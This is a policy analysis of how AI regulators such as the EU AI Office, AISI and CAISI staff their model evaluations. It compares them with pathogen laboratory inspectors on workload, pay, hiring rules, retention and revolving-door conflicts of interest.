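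An AI regulator also has little control over when models appear, whereas the Select Agent Program can spread its inspections over the year at three or four a week. A regulator with 55 evaluators who spend 60 per cent of their time on evaluations has the equivalent of 33 full-time evaluators. If five developers released new models within the same six weeks and each model needed two evaluations, it would need the equivalent of 40. The regulator could postpone research and training for a few weeks, or it could delay some evaluations, but the public might already be using those models by the time they were tested.

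Having fewer developers to supervise reduces a regulator's work, but not in proportion. Evaluators may need months to write a good test of whether a model can assist with biological weapons, but they can then use it on every developer's models. However many developers there are, the regulator still has to design the tests and replace them when models become too capable for them to be useful. It also needs the full range of specialists, even to supervise one developer. If it employs two people in each of six fields so that work can continue when someone is away, it needs at least 12 people.

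The count of evaluations also leaves out document work, such as reading companies' replies to the AI Office's information requests. If each of 30 replies took two people ten days, the task would take 600 person-days, or a year's work for four or five evaluators. Investigations, negotiations with companies and court cases would add more. Software could speed up some of the reading, but people would still have to decide what the answers mean.

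### The AI Office's staff and the targets for it

Reports from 2026 give slightly different sizes for the AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. A Commission official gave Soares a figure of 38 for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of about 40. The sources may have counted at different times or treated vacancies and temporary staff differently, but the gap makes little difference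 to the comparison.

If all 36 people in the lowest count spent 60 per cent of their time on evaluations, the unit could complete about 40 evaluations a year, or four for each of ten developers. But they also have to assess how companies manage risks, and some are probably not engineers or evaluation specialists. If half did evaluations, the unit could complete about two a year for each developer. That might cover one important release in two areas of risk, or two releases in one area each.

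A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two units employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This total measures the Office's enforcement staff better than the 145 people in all six of its teams, although the compliance unit's work extends beyond frontier models. It is reasonable to compare the 55 evaluators in the example with the safety unit, but a complete enforcement staff would also need lawyers and policy specialists like those in the compliance unit.

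Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027, bringing them to about 111 people. Fortune (2026) described an expansion by 38 people as already under way, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the 2027 EU budget. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a higher figure of 53, in a plan that also included running a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision. The figures may not cover the same posts.

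Some of the new posts will go to new work rather than to the existing shortage. Soares quotes the Commission as wanting them for "new enforcement tasks", and the Omnibus gave the Office responsibility for many AI systems as well as for the models they are built on. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies that develop the most capable models. In the example, supervising five developers instead of ten would reduce the need from 55 evaluators to 27, or slightly more because some of the work of designing tests is the same for any number of developers. Touzet's advice seems sensible for a small unit, as long as someone still checks whether another company has caught up.

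In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the units had about a third of that number. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he compared the AI Office with the British AI institute, which had more than 150 staff, and with the Commission's team for online platforms, which was due to reach 200. Neither comparison shows how much work the AI Act creates.

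Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030, but he does not give the calculation behind the number. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also discussed a figure of 160 in 2025, but that figure referred to the staff of the whole Office.

Pour Demain's figure of 160 does not seem excessive under the illustrative formula. If half of the 160 were evaluators, they could carry out about 88 evaluations a year, or nearly nine for each of ten developers, while the other half worked on documents, law and policy. This would leave some room for periods when many new models appeared and for evaluations that took longer than 30 days.

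The Office might reach 160 by the start of 2030 if it kept growing at its recent pace. Voss counted about 30 people working on the Act in December 2024, and the two units had 71 in July 2026. That is an increase of roughly two a month, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reaching 160 would take about the same rate. These are net increases, so the Office would also have to replace everyone who left. Hiring has been difficult even at the top. tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and that the director of the whole Office ran it in the meantime.

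## Competing for recruits on pay and hiring rules

Pay makes it harder for regulators to recruit inspectors, but the difficulty is easy to exaggerate. Fortune (2024) reported that some experienced AI researchers had obtained pay packages of up to $10 million, more than 80 times the highest salary the AI Office was offering in 2025. Very few people will ever have to choose between those two offers, so it is more useful to compare two jobs that the same person could plausibly get in the same year.

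### Pay for laboratory inspectors

HSE offered its molecular biologist £43,765 in 2024, plus a pension contribution of £12,678 a year (29 per cent of salary). In June 2026 it advertised specialist inspector posts in occupational hygiene at £55,063 to £66,338, with pension contributions at about the same rate. The starting salary was 26 per cent higher, but microbiologists may not have received a rise of that size, because occupational hygienists may command higher pay.

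American federal salaries depend on the job's numbered grade and location. In February 2026 APHIS sought a senior inspector for its part of the Select Agent Program at grade 13, with a salary of $106,437 to $172,980 (APHIS, *Interdisciplinary*, 2026). For some applicants, a PhD in a relevant science could replace the required year of specialised experience.

A scientist with that background could also work inside a laboratory. In April, the Defense Health Agency's *Microbiologist (Biosafety)* (2026) advertised a biosafety microbiologist job at a US Army research institute, with a salary of $121,785 to $187,093. The midpoint of that range is about 1.1 times the midpoint of the inspector's, but both jobs are at grade 13, so location may explain most of the difference. People new to the federal government normally start at the bottom of the range, according to USDA's *Interdisciplinary*, a July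 2026 advertisement for a scientist in the same APHIS division.

The ratio of 1.1 compares only two government employers. Biotechnology companies do not have to follow the federal pay scale and may well pay more, while postdoctoral researchers and university biosafety officers may earn less than a grade 13 inspector. A regulator should check pay for all three groups before deciding that pay is its problem, because in GAO's account of the Select Agent Program, workload and travel make it hard to keep staff, and salaries are not mentioned.

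### Pay for AI evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both employ researchers in London to look for weaknesses in AI models and their safeguards. In September 2026 AISI advertised for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models, at five levels of seniority from Level 3 to Level 7. According to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the middle level, Level 5, pays £105,000 to £115,000.

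In January 2026, Anthropic was offering £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares, for a London researcher in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. By May, the range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* was £260,000 to £370,000. A June listing of the same job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, classed it as mid-level.

At the midpoints of their pay ranges, Anthropic pays £315,000 and AISI pays £110,000, a ratio of 2.9. The match in seniority is approximate. The ratio is 3.5 if the Anthropic job is equivalent to AISI's Level 4, and 2.4 if it is equivalent to Level 6.

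The pay gap in the United States is similar. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offered a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 in NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). In September, OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, with a midpoint 2.8 times CAISI's. Another OpenAI safety post offered $295,000 to $445,000 in June, with a midpoint 2.3 times CAISI's.

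The AI Office's advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer. The EU is now recruiting 240 AI specialists for the AI Office and other EU bodies through a competition. Insider.gr reports that their starting salary is €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year. At the exchange rates Transformer used, that is about $126,000, slightly more than the top of the 2025 range. Anthropic's starting salary in London is about €297,000 at the same rates, or 2.8 times the EU figure.

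| Public post | Salary | Comparable post | Salary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APHIS senior inspector | $106,437–$172,980 | US Army biosafety microbiologist | $121,785–$187,093 | 1.1 |
| AISI researcher, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | Anthropic researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | 2.9 |
| CAISI research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | OpenAI safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | 2.8 |
| EU AI specialist | from about €107,000 | Anthropic researcher, London | from about €297,000 | 2.8 |

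The first three ratios compare midpoints, and the last compares starting salaries.

The American figures also show how little the federal pay scale responds to the market. CAISI's range starts at the same salary as the Army microbiologist's. It ends at $197,200, which is also the maximum for a grade 14 branch head in the APHIS select agent division, according to another notice titled *Interdisciplinary* (2026). The US government therefore pays AI scientists roughly what it pays senior biologists, although AI companies pay far more. In Britain, a Level 5 researcher at AISI earns about 1.8 times as much as the specialist inspector HSE advertised for in 2026.

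### How pensions, tax and shares change the gap

Pensions narrow the pay gap in London, but less than a civil servant might expect, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary only, which at Level 5 is £61,620. This adds about £17,900 a year, raising the value of the job from £110,000 to about £128,000. If Anthropic contributed nothing, the ratio of its pay to AISI's would fall from 2.9 to 2.5. British employers generally have to contribute something, so the actual ratio is a little higher than 2.5.

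Tax also narrows the pay gap, because Britain taxes high salaries more heavily. After income tax and National Insurance at current rates, and before any pension contributions, a salary of £110,000 leaves about £72,000 and one of £315,000 leaves about £179,000. The Anthropic researcher therefore takes home about 2.5 times as much.

The effect is stronger in Brussels because EU staff pay little tax, so any comparison of gross salaries makes EU jobs look worse paid than they are. If, for illustration, deductions took a quarter of the EU specialist's starting salary and the Anthropic employee paid British tax on £260,000, the ratio would fall from 2.8 to about 2.1.

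Shares work in the other direction and can easily outweigh both effects. Every £100,000 a year in shares would add about 0.9 to the London ratio. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily get seven-figure packages, according to Transformer, and a $1 million package would be about six times the midpoint at CAISI. But shares are less certain than salary, because their value can fall and employees only come to own them over time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any.

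A frontier developer pays mid-career staff two to three times as much as a government does, excluding shares, and possibly six times as much including them. The gap is probably wider for the most sought-after researchers. No civil service will match those offers, but a regulator doesn't need to recruit all its staff from that group.

### Nationality, vetting and slow procedures

The AI Office can only employ EU citizens. It is also under pressure to recruit from all 27 member states, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he saw this as a political wish rather than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, called the pool of European AI experts very small. Brussels is not a centre of AI, and many of the best experts settle in European cities that are, such as London and Paris, or move to the United States for higher pay.

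Hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The new competition looks unlikely to be quicker. Applications close on 13 October 2026. All applicants then take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, followed by a multiple-choice test in their own field and a test of written communication. Candidates who pass will have shown that they reason and write well, but the EU bodies will still need to find out whether they can test an AI model.

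The AI Security Institute interviews candidates for technical jobs two to four times and has them do practical work such as take-home coding tests, according to its *Careers* page. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, but applicants for its other jobs have to meet the civil service's nationality rules.

HSE has much stricter rules on residence and immigration status than AISI, although both are part of the British government. Applicants for its molecular biology post needed three years' continuous residence in the UK and the right to stay indefinitely, and HSE rejected anyone who required visa sponsorship. A foreign virologist who had just finished a doctorate at a British university would probably have failed the last two conditions. Research laboratories recruit internationally, so HSE is turning away some of the people best placed to understand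 those laboratories.

Security vetting explains part of this. HSE's inspectors need Security Check clearance, which AISI tells applicants usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires at least ten. AISI's *Research Scientist*, which advertised a post on chemical and biological risks, departed from the institute's usual openness by restricting applications to people who could pass Developed Vetting, most of whom are UK nationals. AISI's generous rule therefore helps least in recruiting experts on pathogens, whom an AI inspectorate also needs. A regulator could reduce this problem by restricting secret material to a few posts, so that most of its biologists need only basic clearance.

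The American rules are closer to HSE's than to AISI's. CAISI requires US citizenship (*Apply on USAJobs*), and APHIS accepted only US citizens or nationals for its July post. Recruits at both must pass a drug test. CAISI's recruits must also declare their financial interests, and CAISI reads only the first two pages of a CV. These requirements are reasonable for a government job, but Anthropic employs an immigration lawyer to get visas for people it wants to hire.

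Location also matters. CAISI's December 2025 advertisement let recruits choose between Washington and San Francisco. In San Francisco they can live among AI researchers but have to pay the same rents as OpenAI's staff. AISI is based in London and lets some of its staff work from government offices in six other cities. HSE's microbiology inspectors can work partly from home, but they cover all of Great Britain and regularly spend nights away.

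### Special pay and faster hiring

Governments have tried two main ways around their own rules. Britain pays AISI's technical staff more, and the United States lets CAISI hire faster.

AISI adds a "technical allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary, which recruits can spend as they like. At Level 5 the allowance is £43,380 to £53,380 on a base of £61,620, and at Level 7 it makes up nearly half of total pay. AISI justifies the allowance by the depth of expertise the work requires, and keeps these jobs outside the pay framework for government digital and technology specialists.

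The allowance makes a clear difference to junior pay. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year security research post at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest level pays over 40 per cent more in total, but its base salary is only £39,850. If the two jobs are of similar seniority, AISI without the allowance would lose out on pay to a publicly funded research institute as well as to Anthropic.

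The allowance does not automatically keep up with the market, however. According to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, Level 3 paid £65,000 to £75,000 in October 2025, and it paid the same in September 2026. The base had risen from £35,720 to £39,850, so AISI must have cut the allowance by the same amount. An AI Security Institute advertisement from April 2026 and the September one show the same pattern for Level 4. Staff get a larger pension contribution but no extra pay. Anthropic, by contrast, raised the top of its London range by £100,000 between January and May.

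Such an allowance costs little for a government. Paying the Level 5 allowance to the 55 evaluators in the earlier staffing example would cost about £2.7 million a year. Matching Anthropic's midpoint would cost about another £11 million, before pensions and payroll taxes. AISI started with £100 million, according to Transformer, and the AI Office with €46.5 million. The AI Office could probably afford an allowance, at least for its most technical staff, but Baneth told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales made it hard to attract people from the private sector.

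Fully matching company salaries has drawbacks besides its cost. A company that can raise its top salary by £100,000 in a few months can do it again, and the regulator would have to follow. The regulator would also have to explain to an HSE inspector who has a doctorate and earns £55,000 a year why a government colleague earns more than five times as much. An allowance that narrows the gap is easier to defend, particularly if the regulator reviews it every year against advertised salaries.

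CAISI's main exception is its direct-hire authority, which US agencies can use when an occupation has too few candidates. This authority lets CAISI hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. CAISI also uses NIST's own personnel system, which links pay to performance, but its salaries are still capped at $197,200. Direct hiring may help CAISI reach a candidate before a company does, but it makes little difference once the company has made an offer.

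The results are hard to judge. CAISI advertised for a research scientist in its Applied Systems team in December 2025 and again in February 2026. It may have failed to fill the job the first time, or it may have wanted more than one person. NIST describes its shortage of candidates as "severe" in the notices, but the shortage is the reason for having the authority and doesn't show whether the authority works.

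CAISI may keep some recruits for up to four years without another competition. A fixed term suits people who want a few years in public service before returning to research, and it regularly brings in new skills. It suits inspectors less well because, if training took two years, as it does at HSE, the regulator would get only two years of fully qualified work from each person. An AI regulator could use fixed terms for evaluators, who can start testing models almost at once, and keep permanent posts for those who lead inspections and prepare cases.

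Recruits to CAISI's agent security team may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. This is a strange condition for a job with a severe shortage of candidates. A researcher who left a secure position would accept less than half the pay and a real chance of being out of work within a year.

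Pathogen regulators can also recruit people before other employers do. In a notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, CDC invited recent graduates to apply for jobs inspecting laboratories at biosafety levels 2 to 4. New graduates cost less and have fewer competing offers, but they don't have years of laboratory experience. CDC would have to teach them more of the science than HSE teaches its recruits, and have them inspect alongside experienced colleagues for longer.

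### Why AISI has hired faster than the AI Office

AISI's growth is the best evidence for special treatment. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, while the AI Office had just over 125 in total. AISI had opened only a year earlier. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

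This does not prove that the allowance was responsible, because AISI also had more than twice the AI Office's initial funding and could recruit from most of the world. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, free from much of the usual bureaucracy. The work is different too, since AISI's researchers study advanced models and do not have to enforce a law. Some might have been less interested in a job that involved serving information requests.

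The AI Office did attract good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Its pay and hiring rules seem to have slowed recruitment and narrowed the choice of candidates.

Nationality rules are probably the most important difference after pay, because they determine who can apply. The EU citizenship requirement is also harder to waive than a pay rule, but the AI Office could still hire faster and test practical skills earlier. Neither it nor AISI appears to publish how many candidates refuse its offers, how long it takes to fill a job or how many recruits remain after two years. Collecting those figures would cost almost nothing and would show which obstacle matters most.

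### Keeping inspectors after they join

Laboratory inspectors often spent 30 to 50 per cent of their time, or more, travelling, according to agency reports and inspectors who spoke to GAO. In a working year of 220 days, CDC capped travel at 88 days, while APHIS inspectors were usually away for 110 to 165. GAO gives no resignation rates, so it is unclear how many inspectors left because of the travel.

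APHIS may even be competing with itself for inspectors. The scientist it advertised for in July 2026 would also work on select agents, at the same grade as the senior inspector, but would travel no more than about a quarter of the time. The job includes helping with animal disease outbreaks and natural disasters for several weeks at a time. Still, an inspector with a family might reasonably prefer it, since the grade alone gives no extra pay for travel.

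A travel cap is a useful benefit when an agency can't raise salaries, but it requires the agency to hire more inspectors. If inspectors travel for 60 per cent of their time and the agency limits them to 40 per cent, it needs 50 per cent more inspectors to make the same visits. Basing inspections on risk, as the programme now does, could reduce that number. An extra allowance for nights away would be simpler, but it would not reduce the time inspectors spend away from home.

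Promotion gives inspectors another reason to stay. The APHIS branch chief's salary starts at $125,776, about 18 per cent above the senior inspector's. But a branch chief leads a team and makes policy, and someone good at finding faults in a laboratory may not want to manage people. AISI suits such people better because its advertised levels go up to principal research scientist, which lets technical staff earn more without becoming managers.

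Travel is probably less of a problem for AI evaluators, who can test a model from their own office if the developer provides access. Politics has been a bigger problem, at least in the United States. CAISI was previously called the US AI Safety Institute, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving. The director of NIST had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader when Fortune (2025) reported that month that the institute's staff faced possible layoffs.

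In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, but replaced him before he had finished the formalities of joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months.

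Burns's case is particularly discouraging because he had been willing to take the job on government pay. Other researchers at AI companies will have noticed that someone like them accepted and was then turned away. These leadership changes do not show how many evaluators left. But a regulator that cannot promise a stable job loses one of its few advantages over a company.

### Whether the mission makes up for the pay

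Supporters of public-sector testing bodies often argue that experts will accept lower pay for important work. The work AISI offers is unusually attractive. Recruits can use several frontier models before release, with ample computing power, do research without pressure to produce a commercial product, publish their work and advise ministers. A regulator with the power to fine a company or withdraw its model could offer recruits even more influence.

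The people who joined AISI and the AI Office from large technology companies give this argument some support, because their former employers could almost certainly have paid them more. But this evidence covers only well-known recruits, since nobody lists the people who declined. Some recruits have also left their original roles. AISI now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an academic, as its former research director. It does not give the reasons, and both may have intended to spend only a few years in a demanding public job.

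AI companies can also appeal to recruits who want to make AI safer. Fortune reported in 2024 that a commitment to safety was helping AI companies recruit, after Jan Leike left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic. In its London advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who care about the effects of AI, and OpenAI asks in its advertisement for people motivated by the safety of AI agents. Someone who worries about dangerous models can work on the problem at either company for more than twice the government salary. The companies' researchers also see models much earlier than government testers do.

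A regulator can offer recruits independence that a company cannot, which matters most to people who have stopped trusting the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. He gave up a potentially large sum over this concern, though nothing suggests that he meant to work for a government.

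Most people will find that choice easier when they can afford it. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years beforehand and presumably already owned their shares. A regulator's best candidates may therefore be experienced people who have already made money from AI, if they are willing to sell their shares in the companies they would inspect.

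## Handling staff moves between regulator and industry

Critics call the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction, the revolving door. An inspector who sells their shares in a company has one less reason to favour it, but may still go easy on it out of loyalty to former colleagues or in the hope of working there. A regulator can also have a conflict of interest if it belongs to the same organisation as the laboratories it inspects, and rules about shares and future jobs cannot remove that conflict.

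### Regulators that inspect their own organisation

Many of the experts GAO convened doubted that the Select Agent Program could be fully independent while CDC and APHIS inspected their own laboratories. Both agencies had already tried to separate inspectors from laboratories to some extent. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the programme into an office that had no registered laboratories. The APHIS part used to report to a director whose division had registered laboratories. APHIS later gave the programme's director a direct line to the head of the agency, but did not put this in writing.

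The main safeguard was an agreement that CDC and APHIS would each lead inspections of the other's laboratories. In March 2015 the agencies extended it so that CDC would lead inspections at every laboratory owned by the Department of Agriculture. But by the end of the year, APHIS had led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change, and GAO found that the programme had no process to make sure the agencies followed the agreement.

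According to GAO, the agencies have since begun checking which agency will lead before each inspection and confirming it afterwards. The rule is narrower than the 2015 version, because CDC leads only at laboratories owned by APHIS, not at all of the department's laboratories. An outside review in March 2019 made eight recommendations on independence, and the programme planned to have an independent board reassess the risks regularly. But in June 2026 the Federal Select Agent Program still consisted of a CDC division and an APHIS division.

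Officials had reasons for keeping the inspection programme inside a larger agency. Inspectors can ask scientists elsewhere in the agency about unfamiliar techniques, although the programme tries to limit this help because it creates another conflict of interest. CDC officials also said that their division had been able to react quickly to the live anthrax shipments in 2015 because it was part of an emergency response office. A separate regulator would have to employ more of its own experts or find them elsewhere.

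When foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey in 2007, Britain's environment department, Defra, both regulated the site's laboratories and was a customer for their work. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the rules for the government, concluded that Defra could not act as an independent regulator. He thought an independent one such as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would have acted on letters about the state of the site's drains. Defra officials denied that regulation was responsible for the escape. HSE took over inspection and enforcement from Defra in April 2008, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*.

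Pirbright is weaker evidence for separation than it seems. Defra had assigned less than half of one veterinary official's time to all the laboratories handling the highest category of animal pathogens, and Callaghan also doubted Defra's technical expertise. An independent regulator with so few staff might also have missed the problem with the drains.

British officials told GAO that none of the laboratories HSE oversees belong to it, and that its structure lets it define its own budget and staffing needs. Other countries have found partial solutions. Switzerland permanently transferred the inspection of one laboratory to another jurisdiction. Canada's Public Health Agency remains in the same department as some of the laboratories it regulates.

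No AI regulator owns a frontier developer, but a government that wants the industry to grow can have a similar conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress created a separate regulator in 1974. The main AI bodies are in a similar position today. Other teams in the AI Office promote the use of AI in Europe, AISI belongs to a ministry that seeks investment in AI, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

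The government has recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will give the centre more influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. CAISI cannot protect its evaluators' findings from pressure higher up, however carefully it manages their individual interests.

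### What is known about inspectors' careers

No regulator appears to publish figures on where its pathogen inspectors worked before joining or where they go after leaving. GAO describes inspectors' degrees and the difficulty of retaining staff, but does not trace their careers. Some of HSE's specialist inspectors had probably worked in laboratories that HSE regulated, given their earlier careers. This is hard to avoid when a regulator requires years of laboratory experience. It is unknown whether laboratories hire many former inspectors.

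Moves between AI developers and government are easier to trace because many of the people are well known. AISI and the AI Office recruited people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. One of them, Jade Leung of AISI, has also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI, according to Transformer.

Elizabeth Kelly moved the other way, from government to industry. While leading CAISI's predecessor, she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. There is no sign that she favoured the company, and the institute had no power to penalise it. But an official with enforcement powers could make the same move, and people would reasonably question that official's earlier decisions.

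Some people move to developers from advisory roles. Tino Cuéllar co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group, then in January 2026 became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, he has since left the trust to join the company. He advised on policy and did not inspect anyone, so his case is weak evidence of how inspectors behave.

Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that AI companies hire former officials to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. By contrast, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former officers, found that government service mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Chief AI officers manage their own agencies' use of AI, so inspectors' careers may look different. Even an inspector who returns to an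 old career in industry could have a reason to be lenient.

A previous employer can also count against a recruit. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, reports at the time suggested that the administration forced Collin Burns out of CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. A clear rule about which cases a former employee must avoid might not have saved his job. But it would answer critics better than excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, which would rule out much of the expertise a government needs.

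### Shares, secrets and a handful of employers

Someone who leaves an AI company usually loses any shares that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep). Unvested shares therefore discourage people from joining a regulator, but only vested shares create a conflict of interest once they have joined. An inspector who owns Anthropic shares cannot solve the problem just by avoiding Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic may also gain if the regulator delays a model from OpenAI.

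Recruits from industry can resolve a conflict of interest by selling their shares in a former employer, but this can be hard when the employer is a private company that restricts who may buy its shares and when. A regulator may have to let a recruit start with a limited role and a deadline for selling. It also needs to check holdings in other technology companies, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

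A former employee may know exactly where a developer's safeguards are weak but be bound by a confidentiality agreement to keep the company's secrets. The AI Office, unlike AISI and CAISI, can instead require the company to hand over the relevant documents. Some agreements have also barred criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing vested shares, and the company then abandoned the practice. A regulator should ask recruits about both kinds of agreement before assigning them any cases.

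Developers worry that an inspector will learn their methods and take them to a competitor. This could make companies reluctant to give voluntary testers much access, even if no tester has ever leaked anything.

Staff moves are harder to manage in AI because there are few developers. An American laboratory inspector who avoids a former employer misses one laboratory in 276, while an AI evaluator in the earlier ten-developer example would miss one developer in ten, and several colleagues might have to avoid the same one. Suppose a regulator employs two specialists in each of six fields, and each specialist has an independent 30 per cent chance of having to avoid a particular developer. The chance that at least one field has nobody left to work on that developer is then about 43 per cent. With three specialists in each field, it falls to about 15 per cent.

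### Whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient

One theory is that officials who hope for a job in industry go easy on companies that might hire them. The opposite theory is that they become stricter, because strict enforcement shows potential employers how well they know the rules and how well they could help a company follow them.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office with examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, so it is harder to explain by a special relationship with one employer. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents also seemed to be of lower quality,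 since later patents cited them less often.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, they followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough the SEC was in each case, for example by whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher on average, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

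The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so its data would not show whether a lawyer did a future employer a favour by persuading colleagues not to bring a case. Such a favour would also be hard to detect at an AI regulator, where a decision not to investigate may leave little trace.

Research on financial regulators also supports the more optimistic view. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved between regulators and banks when enforcement was more intense, as would be expected if banks hired former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2017) found that financial firms tended to take less risk after hiring former regulators. This suggests the recruits were useful for more than their contacts,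 but a regulator whose expertise helps a firm may still have favoured it before being hired.

None of these studies is about laboratory inspectors or AI evaluators. The patent study probably overstates the risk in one respect, because patent examiners make many decisions with little help, while an AI evaluation might involve four people and leave any enforcement decision to others. It may also understate the risk, because AI inspectors have only a few likely employers in industry, and these may pay nearly three times as much as the regulator.

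Evaluators may have good reason to be strict, because finding a serious fault in a model shows the skill that developers want. By contrast, managers who decide whether to open an investigation or how large a fine to impose could please a possible employer by quietly closing a case, and are unlikely to impress one with a large fine. A regulator should therefore apply its strictest rules to the people who make enforcement decisions, who will often be lawyers and managers rather than its most technical staff.

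### The rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

Inspectors and evaluators who are government employees already have to follow general rules on conflicts of interest. The table summarises the main ones, which come from US criminal law and federal ethics regulations, the British civil service's management code and Business Appointment Rules, and the EU's Staff Regulations.

| Situation | United States | Britain | EU institutions |
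|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in a regulated company | Commits a crime by working on a matter that affects them, apart from exempt holdings | Must declare relevant holdings, avoid decisions that affect their value, and sell if told to | May not keep a holding large enough to impair independence |
| Used to work for the company | Normally avoids its cases for a year if people could reasonably question their impartiality | Has no standard waiting period; the department decides | Has to pass a check for conflicts before recruitment |
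| Is seeking a job there | Must avoid matters that affect the company | Must report some approaches from employers | Must report any interest that could impair independence |
| Has left for a new job | May never represent the new employer to the government on a specific case they worked on | Needs approval for some jobs for up to two years | Must report new jobs for two years; the institution can forbid or restrict some of them |

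The American rules are strict about what employees do while in government, but fairly relaxed about which jobs they take next. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, but this applies only above a pay threshold that most CAISI evaluators probably don't reach. In principle, an evaluator could test a company's model, withdraw from work involving the company when job talks begin, and join it a few weeks later. The evaluator could not then represent the company to the government on a matter they had worked on.

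Under American banking law, a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar rule would suit an AI regulator well, because it would bar inspectors from the company they knew best and leave other jobs open.

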